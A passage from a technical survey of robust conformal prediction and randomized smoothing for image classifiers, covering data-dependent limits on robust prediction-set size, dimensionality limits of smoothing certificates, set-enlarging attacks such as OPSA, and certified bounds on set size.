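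The error rate also depends on the calibration set. In the CIFAR-10 experiment at r = 0.12, the defender calibrated for a rate of 2.97% on clean images so that an attack could raise it to at most 5%. Over 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each, the measured rate averaged 2.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. For a calibration set one standard deviation worse than average, the smoothing bound allows a rate of 5.9% under attack. With 5,000 calibration images, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points.

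### When a weaker guarantee is enough

The main arguments for weaker guarantees are that they give smaller prediction sets and require less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that most inputs to a deployed system are probably clean, so running thousands of passes on each one is wasteful. They suggest proxy certificates for auditing large datasets, monitoring robustness and processing large volumes of content, where a small rate of errors may be tolerable.

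The main argument against these guarantees is that adversaries choose their inputs. A probabilistic guarantee over random perturbations does not protect against someone who searches for the rare harmful one, and a guarantee against a list of attacks becomes outdated when somebody invents a better attack. Both are therefore poor substitutes for a certificate in a spam filter or malware detector, where attackers can adapt.

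Averaging over clean inputs is a smaller concession. Robust conformal prediction already averages this way, so a defender who accepts its coverage guarantee has little reason to reject proxy certificates for being marginal. Averaging is a greater loss for someone who uses smoothing to decide whether to trust one particular prediction, such as a patient's diagnosis.

The benefit of giving up worst-case coverage is also less clear than it was in 2023. RCP1 handles worst-case perturbations with one pass per input, although its guarantee averages over noise. Its sets averaged 34 labels on ImageNet at r = 0.25, while Ghosh and colleagues' figures imply about 40 for random perturbations at the same radius. The networks differed, so this does not show that worst-case coverage requires smaller sets, which would be impossible with the same scores and the best thresholds. But given these results, an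 advantage of 20 labels over the 2022 method is weak evidence for giving up worst-case coverage today.

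## How small a robust set can be

A weaker guarantee allows smaller prediction sets. Better certificates and models can also shrink them, but only down to a minimum that depends on the data.

### The limit set by the data

Suppose each clean input has one true label, and an adversary can perturb two clean inputs with different labels into the same input. The classifier has to return the same set in both cases, so the set must contain both labels to guarantee that it includes the true one.

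The same argument works for any number of labels. Let M(x̃) be the set of true labels of all clean inputs that the adversary could have turned into x̃. A classifier that always includes the true label in its output must return every label in M(x̃), and it needs no others. So k labels always suffice if and only if the adversary cannot move any k + 1 clean inputs with distinct labels to the same point.

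For example, put three inputs on a line, A at 0, B at 0.6 and C at 1.8, each with its own label, and let r = 0.5. The adversary can move A to any point from −0.5 to 0.5, B from 0.1 to 1.1, and C from 1.3 to 2.3. A single-label classifier must fail on A or B, because whichever label it gives at 0.3, the adversary can move the other input there. A set classifier can protect all three:

| Received input | Smallest safe set |
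|---|---|
| From −0.5 to just below 0.1 | {A} |
| From 0.1 to 0.5 | {A, B} |
| From just above 0.5 to 1.1 | {B} |
| From 1.3 to 2.3 | {C} |

Without an attack, all three inputs get a single label. An attack can add a second label to an input's set if a differently labelled input is up to 2r away. When the input is unperturbed, the other input enlarges its set only if it is within r.

### Allowing an error rate

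A coverage target of 1 − α lets the classifier give up on inputs with a total probability of at most α. Sets of k labels are enough if the classifier can choose these inputs so that the adversary cannot move any k + 1 differently labelled inputs among the rest to the same point. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35, a single-label classifier can reach 95% robust coverage by giving up on B. If all three are equally likely, it can reach only 67%.

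A classifier that chooses its answer at random can sometimes do better. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, calculate the best possible single-label accuracy on any finite dataset. Let p_v be the probability of example v, and q_v the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst perturbation. If several differently labelled examples can reach a common point, their q values add up to at most one, because the classifier gives only one label there. Dai and colleagues prove that there are no other constraints, so the best accuracy is the solution to

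maximise Σ_v p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1

for every group e of differently labelled examples that can reach a common point.

The result extends to sets of k labels if we replace the 1 with k and add the condition q_v ≤ 1. At each received input, the classifier assigns each label the highest q_v among the examples with that label that can reach the input. These values add up to at most k, so the classifier can draw a set of at most k labels that includes each label with probability equal to its value. As with RCP1, the adversary must choose the perturbation before the classifier draws the set.

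Dai and colleagues compare two arrangements of three examples with different labels. If the examples are equally likely, the best robust coverage is:

| Arrangement | One label | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Any two can meet, but not all three | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three can meet at one point | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In the second arrangement, 90% coverage requires an average of 2.7 labels at the meeting point. Small changes in the data can affect such limits. In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the lowest possible single-label error is 2/3 when three classes can reach a common point, but 1/3 when the third class is just out of reach of the other two.

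Any particular attack also gives a lower bound on average set size. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) considers a loss of 1 for each label returned, plus 1/λ if the true label is missing. Including a label with probability p adds 1 to the loss but reduces the expected loss from missing the true label by p/λ, so the set with the lowest expected loss contains the labels with probability above λ. Under attack, p is the label's probability given the input the classifier receives.

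In the example on the line, suppose that A, B and C are equally likely and the adversary moves both A and B to 0.3. Full coverage then requires 1.67 labels on average. At 0.3, A and B are each the true label in half of the cases, so lowering coverage by one percentage point saves 0.02 labels on average. A 90% target still requires 1.47 labels.

*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives the smallest prediction sets that reach the target coverage under each of several distributions, which could come from a finite list of attacks. A perturbation ball allows infinitely many attacks, so the paper's theorem does not directly give the smallest sets for worst-case coverage.

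### How far benchmarks are from the limit

On common image datasets, a robust set rarely needs more than one label in principle at the usual radii. Dai and colleagues found that the lowest possible single-label error on the CIFAR-10 training images is zero at ℓ2 radii of 1 and 2, so a classifier could protect every one of them with a single label at either radius. But the best certified models they found had errors of 60% and 80% at those radii, and BinCP's sets averaged 2.4 labels on test images at a radius of only 0.25.

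Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found the same for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels differ by up to 0.212 in pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. To make them identical, an adversary would have to change values in each image by up to 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. The margin was smallest on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. After three duplicate or very noisy images were removed, the closest pair differed by 0.094, still more than twice the attack radius.

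Some datasets contain the same image twice with different labels, so even without an attack, a prediction set must include both labels to be correct for both copies. *OCCAM* (2024) reports three such duplicates among 20,000 images in CIFAR-100 and eight among 40,000 in ImageNet. At α = 0.1, prediction sets may miss the true label for up to 10% of images, so a classifier can meet the coverage target without covering both labels of these duplicates.

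At larger radii, groups of three or more images can constrain prediction sets without affecting the bound on single-label error. At r = 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues counted 3 million groups of three differently labelled images that could be perturbed into the same image, and 10 million groups of four, but these groups did not change the computed bound on single-label error. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) also finds that larger groups can be ignored to save computation. They matter for set classifiers because, where four differently labelled images can be perturbed into the same image, a set needs at least four labels to always contain the true one. Pairs impose no constraint on a classifier that returns two labels, so checking whether two labels are enough requires looking at groups of three.

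All these measurements come from finite samples. Yang and colleagues found that test images were also far from differently labelled training images, which suggests that close pairs are rare, but images outside the dataset may still include some. Even if no close pairs exist, a developer has to find a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues prove that one exists by constructing a classifier that picks the class containing the possible input nearest to the received one. Building it requires knowing every input that can occur in each class.

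The limit is stricter where classes blend into each other. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a single-label classifier that ignores the boundary between two such classes makes ordinary errors on one side. If it instead changes its label at the boundary, an adversary can change its answer for inputs in a nearby strip whose width is proportional to r. A set classifier can avoid both problems by returning both labels near the boundary.

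### Smoothing in high dimensions

A loose certificate also makes conservative sets larger than necessary. The tightness theorem for top-k sets implies that label probabilities alone cannot give a larger radius than smoothing already certifies, but more information can. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* shows that adding the gradient of the label probability always increases the ℓ2 radius unless the classifier is linear.

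The loss is greatest when the adversary may change every pixel slightly. Changing each of an image's d values by ε moves the image by ε√d in ℓ2 distance, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees protection only against changes of up to R/√d per value. With σ = 0.5 and a unanimous vote from 100,000 noisy copies, R is about 1.9. This covers changes of almost 9/255 per value in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, but only about 1.2/255 in an ImageNet image, which has 150,528. Reaching 8/255 on ImageNet would require a σ of at least 3.2, when the values run only from 0 to 1.

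Other kinds of noise do little better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any continuous, symmetric noise that is independent for each value and has standard deviation σ. They prove that, for p_A ≥ 1/2, the largest certifiable change per value is at most

(σ / (2√(2d))) (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

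The proof uses a classifier whose output depends only on the sum of the values. Changing each value by ε moves the sum by εd, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. A change of a few multiples of σ/√d per value is therefore enough to change the label. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the upper bound on the certified change per value is 2.24σ/√d, and Gaussian noise achieves 1.28σ/√d. Uniform noise is worse in high dimensions because its certified change per value shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

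*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the 1/√d limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct label. It also mentions an algorithm that certifies larger radii by using more detailed statistics but takes 100 times as long.

Larger images can partly compensate by tolerating more noise. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) enlarged the images and raised σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against the change allowed to each pixel value stayed similar.

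*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound that, for Gaussian noise, limits the ℓ2 radius to about 5σ in any dimension. The bound multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball's radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel. Considering only the factor 5/√d would overstate the effect of dimension.

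These limits can make a conformal set useless even when the classes are far apart. A change of 8/255 per value on ImageNet corresponds to r = 12.2. With σ = 0.5, the attack allowance r/σ is 24, so the threshold falls almost to zero and the set contains all 1,000 labels. Yet on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled images were at least 0.18 apart, apart from a few duplicate or noisy images. Single-label sets could therefore be robust on this data to changes of up to half that distance, or about 23/255.

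### Weak scores

Even an exact certificate can give large sets if the model's scores are poor. In the example on the line, suppose the model assigns each point to the nearest of A, B and C, with boundaries at 0.3 and 1.2, so it labels all three clean inputs correctly. The conservative set at a received input contains every label the model predicts within 0.5 of it. At the clean position of A, this set is {A, B}, although {A} would be safe. Between 0.7 and 0.8, it contains all three labels, although two are enough for any received input.

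The sets are larger than necessary because the model gives confident labels to points such as 0.4, where no clean input occurs. If it gave each label a high score only very close to that label's clean input, the same procedure would return the smallest safe sets.

Published comparisons often change both the model and the certificate. On ImageNet at r = 0.02, *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* reports that CAS returned all 1,000 labels, while the Lipschitz method returned an average of 111. Robust sets on this dataset can therefore be much smaller than those CAS returned, but the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from the network and how much from the certificate.

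Higher accuracy under attack does not necessarily mean smaller prediction sets. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that TRADES and MART, two refinements of adversarial training, raised top-1 accuracy under attack but often enlarged the sets. Accuracy depends only on how often the true label ranks first, while set size also depends on how low it ranks in the other cases. For example, to reach 90% coverage, a model that ranks the true label first in 60% of cases and thirtieth in the rest needs sets of 30 labels, while one that ranks it first in 50% of cases and second or third in the rest needs at most three.

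Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, found the opposite for TRADES. Against a standard combination of attacks on CIFAR-10, TRADES produced sets averaging 2.66 labels, compared with 4.16 for ordinary adversarial training. But their ordinary adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, since it classified only 48% of clean images correctly, while TRADES classified 78% correctly.

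### Attacks on set size

Robust coverage does not stop an adversary from adding wrong labels. Suppose a robust method returns every label with a smoothed score of at least 0.40. A clean image scores 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for fox and 0.08 for dog, so its set is {cat}. With r/σ = 0.5, the smoothing bound allows an attack to raise the fox score up to 0.49, while the cat score stays at or above 0.42. The set could therefore grow to {cat, fox} without loss of coverage.

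Bao and colleagues designed an attack called OPSA to enlarge conformal sets. It searches for a perturbation that maximises

Σ_k S((f_k(x̃) − f_y(x̃))/T),

where f_k is the score of label k, y is the true label, and S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. For a small T, this sum is roughly the number of labels that score higher than the true one. The attacker does not need to know α or the defender's threshold.

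The table gives average set sizes for networks trained with TRADES, under attacks that could change each value by up to 8/255. Coverage was between 89% and 91% throughout.

| Dataset | No attack | Projected gradient descent, 40 steps | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.51 | 3.97 | 4.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.81 | 32.04 | 32.30 |
| mini-ImageNet | 10.91 | 43.19 | 44.12 |

OPSA produced slightly larger sets than projected gradient descent, which aims to cause misclassification, so nearly all the growth came from effects that an ordinary attack also produces. Coverage stayed near 90% because Bao and colleagues also attacked the calibration images, which lowered the threshold. The experiment does not show what OPSA would do to a system with a fixed threshold.

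The paper's worked example suggests that OPSA could reduce coverage in that case. Four labels score 3, 5, 3 and 0.6 before the attack and 2.5, 5.5, 3.25 and 0.5 after it, and the first label is correct. Bao and colleagues say the set grows from {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3}, but no fixed threshold gives {1, 2} before the attack, since labels 1 and 3 have the same score. With a threshold of 3, the set shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3} and loses the correct label.

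Bao and colleagues also trained networks against OPSA. Under this attack, the prediction sets averaged 3.11 labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.02 for networks trained with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, they averaged 32.07, almost the same as with TRADES.

### Certified upper bounds on size

To certify that no attack can produce a set with more than m labels, a defender has to bound the set size over the whole ball around the clean input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* shows that, for ordinary conformal sets, every set an attack can produce lies inside the conservative set of the clean input, so the size of that conservative set is an upper bound. If the system returns conservative sets, the defender must compute the bound with a radius of 2r, by the earlier result on how far these sets can change.

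This bound counts every label that an attack could add, even if no single attack could add them all. A joint bound can be much tighter. Suppose that labels enter the set at a smoothed score of 0.20, r/σ = 0.5, and a clean image scores 0.60 for cat and 0.10 for each of four other labels. An attack could raise any one of these four to 0.217, so bounding each label separately allows all five labels. But any two of the four start with a total of 0.20, which an attack can raise to at most 0.366, less than the 0.40 they would need to enter together. The set can therefore contain at most two labels.

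A defender could also bound the average set size under attack by computing an upper bound for each of a sample of new clean images, averaging these bounds, and adding an allowance for sampling error. The images need no labels, because set size does not depend on which label is correct. With ten possible labels, 1,000 images and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of 0.48. If the bounds average 3.2, the average size under the worst attack is at most about 3.7.

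Like robust coverage, this guarantee holds on average over inputs. For sets that always keep the true label, no upper bound on their size can be smaller than the limit determined by the data.

### When a large set still helps

Dai and colleagues study a game in which the adversary must give the classifier a list of m labels that includes the true one. When the adversary can perturb three equally likely examples with different labels to the same input, a list of two labels raises the best possible accuracy from 1/3 to 1/2. The list helps because it depends on the true label, whereas a defender computes a robust set from the received input alone. The robust set therefore adds no information for a classifier that already makes perfect use of that input.

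Real users cannot do that, and they often have other information. If a robust set reduces 1,000 possible diseases to 20, a doctor can use the patient's history and further tests to choose among them. An adversary who enlarges the set to 200 makes this work slower and more expensive. But the doctor can see that a set is large, and cannot tell from a small set alone that the true disease is missing.

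Size also matters less when many labels lead to the same decision. A set of 34 dog breeds is enough to establish that a photograph shows a dog, and a car should brake for both labels in {pedestrian, cyclist}. The set {pedestrian, empty road} also has two labels, but the car should brake for only one of them.
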